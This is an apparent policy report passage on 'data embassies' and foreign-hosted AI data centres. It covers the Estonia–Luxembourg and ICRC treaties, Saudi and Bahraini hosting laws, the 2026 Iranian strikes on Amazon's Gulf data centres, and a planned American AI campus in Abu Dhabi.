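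A Luxembourg parliamentary committee considered an online attack on the data centre fairly unlikely because it would have no internet connection (Chambre des Députés, *Rapport de la Commission des Affaires étrangères et européennes*, 2017). e-Estonia says the centre can run the most critical government services as well as store backups. Running services for people in Estonia would require some kind of connection, which would give attackers more opportunities than an offline archive does.

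Estonia does not control the whole supply chain either. According to Nighat, Microsoft helped test whether the project would work technically, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the cloud infrastructure. The treaty limits what Luxembourg's officials can do, but it cannot guarantee that a supplier's hardware is free of hidden flaws.

### The Red Cross and Monaco

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021 to keep a backup of government data there. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war, is a more revealing case because it is not a state. It began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, but treaties have since given it a public mandate, and more than 110 countries grant it privileges and immunities.

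The ICRC holds information that could endanger people if it leaked, such as the medical records of survivors of sexual violence and details of its confidential talks with warring parties. Its agreement with Luxembourg entered into force on 5 September 2023. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who work for the ICRC, explain that the agreement borrows definitions and several clauses from the Estonian one and goes further.

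The main addition is Luxembourg's promise not to interfere with the ICRC's property or archives "by cyber means". The agreement does not define the phrase, but Raab-Gray and Marelli interpret it as covering remote access, disruption, alteration of data and surveillance by the state. Luxembourg must also leave the ICRC's data alone while it travels over networks in the country. The Estonian agreement protects communications in general terms, but most of its language about entry and seizure suits physical premises better than a network.

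The protection also covers ICRC data that an outside company stores or processes. Luxembourg cannot force that company's staff to disclose what they learned while working for the ICRC. Any agreement Luxembourg makes with another country to share data for criminal investigations must state that the ICRC's data is excluded.

Luxembourg accepted a weaker duty to defend the ICRC against other attackers. It must share certain information it has about cyber operations that could harm the ICRC's systems, under a procedure the two sides still had to agree on separately. The text does not expressly require it to stop an attack. One reason is the ICRC's neutrality. If Luxembourg retaliated against a state, that state might blame the ICRC and refuse it access to prisoners or the wounded.

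Under the agreement, the ICRC's part of a data centre is inviolable whether Luxembourg provides it or the ICRC rents it from a private company. But Luxembourg has a specific duty to protect a data centre against intrusion and damage only if Luxembourg provides it. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, the authorities might be unable to protect a commercial site as well.

Neither agreement binds other countries. Austria made this point about data embassies in a 2024 statement on international law, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a reference page from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO. Austria added that a cyber operation destroying government data in a data embassy might violate the sovereignty of both the host country and the country that owns the data. This does little to protect a company that owns model weights, because a thief who copies them destroys nothing and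 a company has no sovereignty to violate.

### Whether "embassy" is the right word

Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, sees the Estonian centre as evidence that a state can exercise sovereignty outside its own territory. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she argues that Estonia keeps control by combining tailored law with technology. She describes the agreement as a special treaty regime that gives the centre diplomatic status. She also examines other countries' obligations to the centre under diplomatic law, the laws of war and the principle of sovereignty. Those obligations could partly fill the gap Austria identified.

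Jovan Kurbalija, who writes about digital diplomacy, thinks the term "digital embassy" misleads the public and policymakers, because an embassy represents its country and deals with the host society, while a protected data store does neither. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises his argument and lists his alternatives, which include "diplomatic enclave" and "diplomatic funduq", named after the inns where foreign merchants once lodged and stored their goods.

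Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, raises a more practical objection in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, which is that supporters of the idea often assume an embassy is foreign territory and that data inside it is therefore under the home country's law. A speaker promoting the project makes this mistake in Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*, calling Estonia's embassies "our sovereign territory".

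The critics are right to object to the word "embassy". Luxembourg's memorandum states that the centre is not one, so Rachovitsa's phrase "diplomatic status" is too strong, and the agreement leaves some room for Luxembourg's law. But her main argument does not depend on the name. Estonia owns the machines, decides who enters, and can keep its data unreadable to Luxembourg. Those are real powers, even though Luxembourg controls the building and everything outside it.

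Under the Estonian agreement, firefighters do not have to wait for permission to enter, and the owner's technicians do not have immunity. An owner who took the name "data embassy" literally might expect otherwise and make practical mistakes.

### From backups to AI

The agreements show that a willing host can give a data centre much of an embassy's legal protection without treating it as a diplomatic mission. A treaty between the United States and a host could class model weights as protected archives and exempt chips from seizure. An arbitration clause like Estonia's would also let the United States bring a legal claim, but a tribunal that takes months to assemble could not stop a theft.

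Some organisations already want to extend the idea to AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* describes sites that would give governments access to storage and to computing or AI infrastructure abroad. At Davos in January 2026, the World Economic Forum discussed a standard framework for such sites. A Swiss official likened the framework to a Vienna Convention but conceded that "digital embassy" was "somewhat of a misnomer". According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), the forum's Cathy Li suggested that governments could train models at home and run them abroad.

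These proposals mostly concern governments' own data and services. Estonia and Monaco store public records, and the ICRC has a humanitarian mandate from states. A host might reasonably hesitate to give a profit-making company the same immunity from local courts, because the company's suppliers and employees could then struggle to collect money it owed them. Yeong considers the Estonian and Monégasque backups of little use to businesses. Saudi and Emirati offers to host foreign data centres under foreign law are aimed more directly at commercial customers.

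Scale is another difference. Euronews described Estonia's data in terabytes. The weights of even a very large model might take up only a few terabytes, so a room like Estonia's could hold an encrypted copy while the company kept the key at home. But a secret, isolated room cannot run a model for customers, because that takes many chips, a great deal of power and a network connection.

A government hosting a large AI cluster would also know less about what the machines were doing. Luxembourg could accept sealed servers because it knew they held an ally's records. The AI cluster's host might worry that someone was using it for cyberattacks, and might demand logs or inspections before promising not to enter. Rules would then have to limit what inspectors could see, so that they could not copy the weights while checking for misuse.

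An American company renting space in a commercial data centre would be in much the same position as the ICRC when it rents privately. Under the same terms, the host's officials would have to stay out, but the host would have no specific treaty duty to guard the building. The United States would have to negotiate that duty separately, and if the host was less secure than Luxembourg, the duty would have to require more than the host's usual standard of protection.

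## Saudi and Emirati offers to host foreign data centres under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let foreign governments and companies use data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), the Saudi telecoms regulator, published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, has since pitched a similar service to foreign governments, and Bahrain has had a narrower law since 2018. Nighat calls Saudi Arabia and Bahrain "sovereignty-sellers" because they hope to earn money and influence by hosting foreign data.

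### Three kinds of hub

A hub is a data centre in Saudi Arabia, or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one. The draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies".

A private hub is for a foreign government's own use. That government, which the draft law calls a "guest country", would sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia and run the hub under the guest country's laws. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". The bilateral agreement would set the extent of these immunities and privileges. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), Saudi Arabia would also provide protection and the necessary resources.

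The company that runs an extended hub is called the operator. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the operator may use the hub for itself or for its subscribers. The guest country's law governs the hub, so that country must still sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia. It must also guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows good practice in data protection and cybersecurity.

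A virtual hub requires no agreement between governments. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs it for foreign customers, and each customer's content falls under the law of the country where that customer is domiciled or incorporated. Saudi Arabia must first approve that country as a "designated foreign state". That country's courts could then order the provider to preserve or disclose the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, according to O'Connell (2025) in *KSA*.

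CST (2025) presents private hubs as a service for countries, and extended and virtual hubs as a way for major AI and cloud companies to serve customers worldwide.

### What Saudi Arabia could still do

Saudi officials could enter a private hub in an emergency, but summaries of the draft law differ on what counts as an emergency. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) lists fires, floods and cybersecurity threats. Luxembourg has a similar right to enter Estonia's server room in a fire or other urgent danger, but cybersecurity would be a much broader reason for entry. Hackers probe large data centres constantly, so a government that wanted to get in could usually point to a threat. A team investigating a cyberattack would also probably ask to log in to the servers, which firefighters have no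 need to do.

Saudi Arabia would also keep the power to "take action" over a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing a customer's content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. That condition might cover an AI model that writes computer code and answers questions about politics, though it is unlikely to cover a backup of a land registry.

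The Council of Ministers, the Saudi cabinet, could end any agreement or cancel any approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. Pinsent Masons adds that no part of the law may be read as prejudicing Saudi security, sovereignty or diplomatic relations, which could give officials an argument against almost any of the protections.

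After termination, the protections would continue for a while so that customers could move out. Pinsent Masons gives the period as 120 days for hubs in general, or longer if the termination notice allows it. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, also says guest countries would have 120 days to retrieve their data. But Al Tamimi & Company, whose summary follows the draft article by article, applies the 120 days only to virtual hubs and says private and extended hubs keep their privileges for whatever period the bilateral agreement specifies. If that is right, the United States could negotiate more than 120 days for those hubs.

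An AI company could easily move its model weights within 120 days, but moving its chips would be harder. Pinsent Masons describes the period as time to migrate "data and services", and the law firms' summaries mention no right to take servers out of the country. The company might also have nowhere else to run the chips, since a new site can wait years for power. Estonia has better terms in Luxembourg, which must give it 24 months' notice and return its equipment as well as its data. Embassies also have better terms, because the Vienna Convention sets no date after which a host may stop protecting the premises when relations are broken off.

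### Still a draft

Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide from the international law firm CMS, also lists it as unenacted, and Nighat still called it a draft in late August 2026. None of the three sources names a country that has signed a hub agreement.

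In the meantime, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) reports, the Saudi cabinet declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and regulators then issued a series of policies on responsible AI, risk management and cybersecurity. The final hub law could differ from the draft, so a company should not plan a site around the draft's protections.

### Bahrain's law and G42's pitch

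Bahrain has gone further than Saudi Arabia in that its law is in force. Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* deals with cloud services for foreign customers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, explains that the decree lets foreign countries apply their own laws to designated cloud environments in Bahrain, subject to case-by-case approval. Bahrain granted Switzerland this right in 2022.

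The Bahraini law most resembles the Saudi virtual hub, since it mainly changes whose law governs the data. The World Economic Forum describes no protected premises or immunity for staff. Swiss law would govern a Swiss customer's files, but Bahraini police could presumably still enter the building with whatever authority Bahraini law requires.

G42's offer is more commercial. Semafor reports that the company wants governments to use its infrastructure and software as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime. It also offers lower costs to countries where energy and land are expensive. The data would stay under the customer country's law.

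But G42 cannot deliver all of this alone. It can sign a contract, lock the server room and hire guards. Only the Emirati government can promise that its police will stay out or that its courts will not order the servers seized. Semafor mentions no Emirati statute or treaty behind the pitch, so a customer would need to ask for one. India has been exploring a data embassy arrangement with the Emirates, according to Nighat, who does not report a signed agreement.

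### How the hubs compare with an embassy

The table sets the law firms' accounts of the Saudi draft against the Vienna Convention.

| | Embassy | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may run one | A foreign government | A foreign government | An approved company, if a guest country signs an agreement | A Saudi-incorporated provider with Saudi approval |
| Host entry | Only with consent | In emergencies | As for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | No special limit described |
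| Host's duty to guard | "All appropriate steps" | "Protection", with no standard described | As for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | None described |
| Seizure of equipment | Forbidden | Depends on the bilateral agreement | Unclear | No immunity described |

On paper, a private hub comes close to an embassy. In some ways it suits computing better, because the draft lists data and the "technology stack" among the things that could have immunity. An extended hub's protection is less certain. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the draft unclear on whether it would have the same privileges, and Singh describes its privileges as limited.

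The biggest gap concerns guards. The law firms' summaries do not mention who would guard the site, whether a guest country could bring its own guards, or whether those guards could carry weapons. They also do not explain when Saudi forces would have to defend the site. "Protection" could mean a police post outside or only a promise to answer calls for help.

The Vienna Convention is also vague about guards, but American embassies have settled the details with host governments over decades. A hub agreement would have to settle them from the start. Otherwise, Saudi rules on private security would presumably govern what the company's guards could do. The Estonian treaty at least requires Luxembourg to match the protection it gives its own facilities, and a similar clause might work in Saudi Arabia, which has valuable sites of its own to guard.

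### What an American company could get

Private hubs are only for governments, so an American AI company could not have one. It could run an extended hub if the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and keep both its own models and its customers' data there. This would give a private company more of an embassy's protection than anything Luxembourg has agreed with Estonia.

In return, Washington, as guest country, would have to guarantee to Saudi Arabia that a private company obeyed the rules, and it would probably want the right to inspect the company's work. Outside the hub, the company would remain under Saudi law unless it obtained an exemption. Even if Saudi police had to stay out of the server hall, they could arrest an engineer at home and demand a password.

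The company could use a virtual hub without a bilateral agreement if Saudi Arabia approved the United States as a designated foreign state. If it rented space from a Saudi provider, its model weights would probably count as customer content, which includes software and data that a customer stores or processes. American courts would then have jurisdiction over them. If the company set up a Saudi subsidiary to run the hub, the subsidiary would be the provider, and it is less clear that a provider's own weights would count as customer content. Neither arrangement would protect the building or the chips.

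The US government may have its own reason to want a hub. In May 2025, EnterpriseAM relayed a Bloomberg suggestion that "data embassies" could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi Arabia. The aim would be to stop China from acquiring military AI through Saudi companies such as Humain, which was planning a 500-megawatt facility with the chipmaker Nvidia. American chips came with the condition that Saudi Arabia avoid Chinese AI technology, but it was uncertain how anyone would enforce this. A hub under American law could help if the agreement let American officials count the chips and check who was using them. The host might reasonably see that as supervision of its own industry and ask for something in return.

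### A statute or a treaty

Bahrain's law and the Saudi virtual hub rest on domestic statutes, which the host can amend alone and its own courts would normally interpret. Changing a treaty generally requires both countries' consent, and under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking one.

The World Economic Forum notes that a host country can put a statute into effect faster than two countries can negotiate a treaty. A company can also benefit from a statute when its own government has no interest in negotiating.

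Defenders of the statutory approach can argue that a host would hesitate to change its law. If Bahrain rewrote its law to reach one customer's data, other customers would probably leave. That is a good reason to expect fair treatment in an ordinary commercial dispute, but a weaker one in a war or a spying scandal, when a government may care more about what is on the servers than about future business.

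The Saudi private and extended hubs would combine a statute with a bilateral agreement, which is safer, but the two could conflict. Suppose the agreement required two years' notice to end it, but the Council of Ministers used its statutory power to end it at once. Saudi Arabia would be breaking its promise to the United States, but Saudi law would let its police enter the building. The United States should insist that the agreement prevail over the statute and that Saudi Arabia make this binding on its own officials. It should also ask for arbitration like Estonia's.

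Saudi Arabia's power to terminate is not in itself a reason to reject its offer, since a host can also close an embassy and Luxembourg can end its agreement with Estonia. The terms of exit matter more: how much time the owner gets to leave, who guards the site until then, and whether the owner can take its machines.

### Who controls the building

Nighat's main objection applies to treaties as well as statutes. She describes data embassies as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control. Whatever law governs the data, the host still controls the roads, the electricity and the police. Luxembourg was a stable host, and European Union law supported its agreement with Estonia. The Gulf offers have no comparable legal structure, and it is harder to argue that the region is stable after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

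Supporters answer that the owner can keep control by technical means. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that a government never give the host or a provider its encryption keys or control over access. The World Economic Forum wants hosts to permit encryption for which no intermediary holds a key. These measures work well for stored files but less well for a model in use, because the chips need its weights in readable form.

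Nighat also argues that calling these sites embassies obscures a dependence on technology companies. Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a government that moved its data there to gain independence would be using American chips, cloud platforms and software. For an American company, this is closer to an advantage, because a host that seized its servers would lose access to American repairs and updates, although the chips would keep working for some time. But the company would itself depend on Saudi or Emirati power stations, even if the site were called an embassy.

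### Proposals for common rules

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and Bain published a framework for digital embassies that covers political commitment, the legal agreement, data management, technical safeguards and day-to-day operations. Several of its suggestions would suit an AI data centre. The parties would log every request by the host for access, and a joint commission could review the records. They would rehearse what to do if the power or network failed. They might also agree time-limited guarantees that a surge in the host's own demand would not reduce the guest's access. Such guarantees matter because a host short of electricity could stop an AI cluster without entering it.

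The framework is voluntary and is meant to support bilateral agreements. None of its five headings covers guarding the site against an armed attack. Its listed contributors include people from G42 and Amazon Web Services, companies that could profit from digital embassies.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper, also from May 2026, ranks these arrangements on four levels, from lowest to highest. The first is backing up essential data, and the second is restarting government systems from abroad. The third is continuing to deliver public services from there, and the fourth is using foreign computing power that a country could not build at home. The institute wants governments to agree on access, liability and non-interference before a crisis, and to rehearse for sanctions and armed conflict.

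It also suggests two-way arrangements, in which each country hosts some of the other's systems. This could restore part of the reciprocity that protects embassies. Saudi Arabia might be more careful with an American hub in Riyadh if it kept some of its government servers in Virginia. The exchange would be uneven, since a few racks of Saudi records would be worth much less than a large AI cluster, but the records might be hard to replace.

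The World Economic Forum's framework binds nobody, so it is much weaker than the Vienna Convention, to which a Swiss official compared it at Davos. A binding convention could set minimum terms for entry, protection and departure, so that each guest country would not have to negotiate them alone. It could also prohibit other countries from attacking or hacking the sites, which a bilateral agreement cannot do.

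States are probably not ready to write a multilateral treaty on data embassies. The 1961 Vienna conference could draw on centuries of practice in receiving ambassadors, whereas only a few data embassies exist, and they mostly hold public records. Governments have little experience with hosts that want to enter a data embassy, or with data embassies that hold a company's AI model. The United States would probably get usable terms sooner by negotiating with one host at a time.

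## Amazon's Gulf data centres in the 2026 war with Iran: what a host owes a private company

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones across the Gulf. By the morning of 2 March, Iranian drones had damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The attackers in Tehran and Benghazi had come through the gate, where police could in principle have stopped them, but this time another state's armed forces attacked from the air.

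### Three damaged data centres

AWS divides each region into "availability zones" with separate sites and power supplies, so that one fire or flood should not disable them all. Its Emirati region had three. According to the company's status notices, which give the fullest account of the damage, objects struck a data centre in one of these zones at about 16:30 local time on 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on.

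AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of a whole zone, and at first it kept working normally. On the morning of 2 March, local time, a second Emirati zone lost power and S3 began to fail. A zone in Bahrain went down at about the same time. AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two Emirati facilities directly and that another had struck close to the Bahraini one. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

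Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). AWS listed Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, among the services disrupted in both countries. The company reported no data theft.

AWS raised its estimate of the recovery time from several hours on 1 March to at least a day by 2 March and several months on 30 April. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in the first Emirati zone. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

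Bahrain fared worse. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed another disruption there on 24 March. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain. AWS has not confirmed that strike, but its notices record the loss of a second Bahraini zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable. In September it gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had urged since March. The company plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

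On 21 July the Guards also claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that neither Amazon nor Bahraini or US officials had responded. If the claim is true, the missiles hit a cloud region that had been offline for months.

Iran gave more than one reason for attacking Amazon in Bahrain. After the March strike, its Fars news agency said on Telegram that Iran had targeted the site because such centres support the enemy's military. In April the Guards described their attack as retaliation for the assassination of Iranians. They called it their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain,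 threatens more attacks* adds that the April attack was part of an operation against seven sites with American or Israeli links.

### Attacks on US missions in the same weeks

Iran also attacked American diplomatic missions. Early on 3 March, two drones hit the US embassy in Riyadh. The Saudi defence ministry reported a limited fire and some material damage (Azhari, *US embassy in Riyadh hit by drones, Saudi defence ministry says*, 2026). An Iranian strike also hit the US embassy in Kuwait, and both embassies closed that day (The Times of Israel, *US shuts its embassies in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait*, 2026).

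On 8 March the State Department ordered non-emergency government employees to leave Saudi Arabia. OSAC, the department's security advisory service for Americans abroad, told those who remained to stay away from the embassy and from the consulate in Dhahran. The missions had already stopped routine consular work.

There is little public information about the damage to the US embassy in Riyadh. Financial Radars' *Saudis underplayed damage to US embassy from Iran strike*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the damage was greater than the Saudis admitted and that several hundred people might have been in the affected area during working hours. It also lists Baghdad, Dubai and Erbil among the cities where Iran targeted US missions. Without the original report or an American damage assessment, it is hard to tell which account of the Riyadh damage is right.

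The Saudis did try to defend the area. Allen (2026), in *US Embassies in Middle East Targeted by Drones, Mobs*, cites the defence ministry's statement that it had intercepted eight drones near Riyadh and Al-Kharj, and reports no injuries at the embassy. Much less is public about what Emirati and Bahraini forces did to protect Amazon's data centres. AWS mentions firefighters and close work with local authorities, but not whether anyone tried to shoot down the drones.

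On the available evidence, Amazon suffered the greater loss. An embassy that sends its staff home can still negotiate by telephone, but a cloud company needs working machines to provide its service.

### What the hosts owed Amazon

Because Amazon's data centres were not mission premises, the relevant duty was full protection and security, a standard in many investment treaties. Arbitrators have generally read it as a duty of reasonable care, although its name suggests a guarantee.

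The leading case is *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990). Asian Agricultural Products Ltd, a Hong Kong company, owned part of a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka, where the government was fighting Tamil rebels. In January 1987 the farm was destroyed and more than 20 of its workers died during an operation by the security forces. The company argued that the British–Sri Lankan investment treaty, which also covered Hong Kong companies, made the government strictly liable, no matter who had destroyed the farm or how careful the government had been.

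The tribunal rejected strict liability. It held that the host owed "due diligence", meaning the precautions a well-run government would take in similar circumstances. The company could not prove that government troops had destroyed the farm, but it still won. The government suspected that rebels had infiltrated the workforce, and two of the three arbitrators thought it should have asked the managers to remove the suspects before sending in troops. They awarded the company $460,000 of the roughly $8 million it had claimed.

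A similar promise in a 1955 treaty covered the two hostages in Tehran who had no diplomatic status, and the International Court of Justice held that Iran had broken it. But Iran had the means to help them and did nothing. A Gulf state that fired at incoming drones and missed some would be in a much stronger legal position.

Whether an American company can use this standard depends on the country:

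| Host | Treaty with the United States | Protection clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Investment treaty, in force since 2001 | Full protection and security |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 | Full protection and security, defined as the level of police protection that customary law requires |
| Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar | No investment treaty or free trade agreement | None |

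The two data centres that were hit directly were therefore in a country that had made no such treaty promise to American investors. The Emirates still owed Amazon a basic duty of care under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. But Amazon could not take the Emirates to arbitration over that duty without the Emirates' consent, so it would have to persuade the US government to take up its case. If Amazon owned the Emirati business through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the Emirates, such as the United Kingdom, the subsidiary might be able to bring a claim under that treaty.

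In Bahrain, Amazon could start arbitration itself. The Bahraini treaty also has a clause on war losses. If Bahrain compensates its own companies or those of other countries for such losses, it must treat American companies at least as well. The clause does not otherwise oblige Bahrain to pay for damage that an enemy causes.

### When another state attacks

Neither Article 22 nor the standard of full protection and security requires a host to stop every attack, so Saudi Arabia did not breach the Vienna Convention merely because two drones got through. A court would ask what the Saudi government knew and what it could reasonably have done.

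An investment tribunal would face the same questions about Bahrain, as well as the less settled question of whether these clauses cover attacks by a foreign state's air force. Governments wrote the clauses mainly with riots, crime and insurgency in mind, and tribunals have rarely had to apply them to such attacks. The Omani agreement's reference to police protection suggests a narrow reading. Even under a broader reading, a tribunal would hesitate to say that Bahrain should have moved an air defence battery from a port or a residential district to a cloud company's building.

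Amazon's best argument would follow *AAPL* and focus on easy precautions. If Bahrain had received a specific warning and failed to pass it on, for example, Amazon might have a case. The argument would be stronger for April than for March, because by April the Guards had publicly threatened such companies and one Amazon site in Bahrain had already been damaged. But Amazon knew this too, and it would have to identify something useful that Bahrain failed to do.

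The attacker is a more natural defendant, since a state that uses force unlawfully owes reparation for the damage, but the money is hard to collect. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council set up a commission that paid about $52 billion to governments, companies and individuals, largely from Iraq's oil revenue. This was possible because Iraq had lost the war and no permanent member of the Council blocked the scheme. Amazon could not count on similar conditions for a claim against Iran.

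An embassy's guards, walls and open ground do not stop a drone. Guards are useful again after the strike, because a burnt-out data centre may still contain working chips and readable disks, and firefighters, repair crews and local officials will all need to enter. The owner should account for every disk that leaves the site.

### Air defence, hardening and dispersal

Shooting down a drone can cost far more than building one. Common estimates put an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000, while the newest interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has estimated that a new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion, including its missiles. Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper and suit slow targets better, but they have a short range and are of little use against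 ballistic missiles.

An extra $1.1 billion might be tolerable for a very large AI campus, but a company cannot simply buy a Patriot battery. The host's armed forces or American forces in the country control air defences and decide what to protect first. Drones reached the embassy in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, despite the country's extensive air defences.

Hardening a building limits the damage when a weapon gets through. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Emirates are revising their plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre project, one of the largest outside the United States, because of the war. A network of smaller, hardened sites would replace a single campus of ten square miles (about 26 square kilometres), according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The government is also considering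 putting parts of its infrastructure underground, possibly including this project (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*).

Concrete and earth can shield the servers, but a data centre also needs electricity and cooling, and some of its power lines and cooling equipment will probably stay on the surface. The first Emirati zone went offline partly because firefighters cut the power, which could also happen at an underground site.

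Dispersal helps only if the sites are far enough apart. AWS already spread each region over several zones, but it keeps them within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can move quickly between them. That is far enough apart to protect against a flood or a failed substation, but not against a state that can hit several sites in a day. The whole of Bahrain would fit within that distance, and AWS conceded in its September notice that the damage there exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

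During the crisis, AWS advised customers in the Emirates to recover their work in other regions, ideally in Europe. An AI company would normally have copies of its model weights elsewhere, but to run them it must either pay for idle spare chips or find some to rent in an emergency. In Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, stresses how scarce this capacity is. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, so it could absorb the loss of several buildings, but a smaller developer with most of its chips in one Gulf state might not survive such a loss.

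### Whether the data centres were lawful targets

The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives. The usual definition, in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, requires that an object make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the definition as customary law.

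Iran considers any facility in the Middle East that the US military uses a legitimate target, according to NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*. That rule is too broad, because a server that stores a base's canteen orders almost certainly does not meet both parts of the definition, though one that helps analysts choose targets for air strikes may well do so.

Iran's factual case is incomplete too. Fortune reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. This does not show that any of that work runs in Bahrain or the Emirates, and AWS has separate regions inside the United States for classified government work. Outsiders still cannot rule out that some of it runs in those two countries, because neither Amazon nor the military publishes where each task runs.

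Fars made Iran's position worse by saying that the Bahrain strike was partly meant "to identify the role of these centers". The wording may be a poor translation, but taken literally it reverses the order the law requires, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it.

Even if the site hosted military work, Iran would have had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The same building may serve banks and hospitals. Lawyers disagree about how much the disruption to them counts, since the rule refers to deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects but not to lost payments or interrupted services.

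The United States would have trouble rejecting the whole argument in principle, because in 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade partly on the grounds that it belonged to a military communications network. American lawyers would probably do better to dispute what the Bahraini data centre was doing. They could also argue that Iran had no right to use force in Bahrain or the Emirates, whatever the target. Iran would presumably answer that these countries host American forces.

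Embassy-like status would change little for the data centres. Article 22 binds the host state, and lawyers dispute whether it also binds a third state that attacks an embassy from outside. Iran took the view that it does in April 2024, after an Israeli air strike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus. Israel said the building was a military site. Under the laws of war, an embassy is normally protected as a civilian object, but like any office block, it can lose that protection if it is used for military action.

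A government may obtain compensation more easily than a company. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, the US government called the bombing a mistake and paid China $28 million for the building. An agreement giving a data centre embassy-like protection might encourage the US government to seek compensation for an attack on it. But the agreement would also draw the enemy's attention to the site's connection to the US government, when the enemy was already attacking American embassies.

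Separating military work from civilian work would strengthen a company's legal position more. In 2023 an advisory board convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments and technology companies keep the two on different infrastructure as far as possible. A company could refuse military customers at its Gulf sites and let an independent auditor confirm it. That would weaken the legal case for an attack, but it might not prevent one, since the Guards justified the April strike partly as revenge.

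## An American AI campus in Abu Dhabi: applying the embassy arrangement step by step

The largest planned American AI site outside the United States is under construction in the Emirates, where Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in March 2026. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to the Straits Times. The base hosts US troops and came under attack in the same war. In April Iran's armed forces named the first phase of the campus as a possible target in a video that showed a map of the site.

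The two governments announced the project on 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would have 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres, and American cloud companies would use the campus to serve customers in that area, which is mainly inference work.

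### Who owns and runs the campus

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. American companies on this campus therefore cannot rent from a landlord unconnected to the host's security services, as an embassy usually can.

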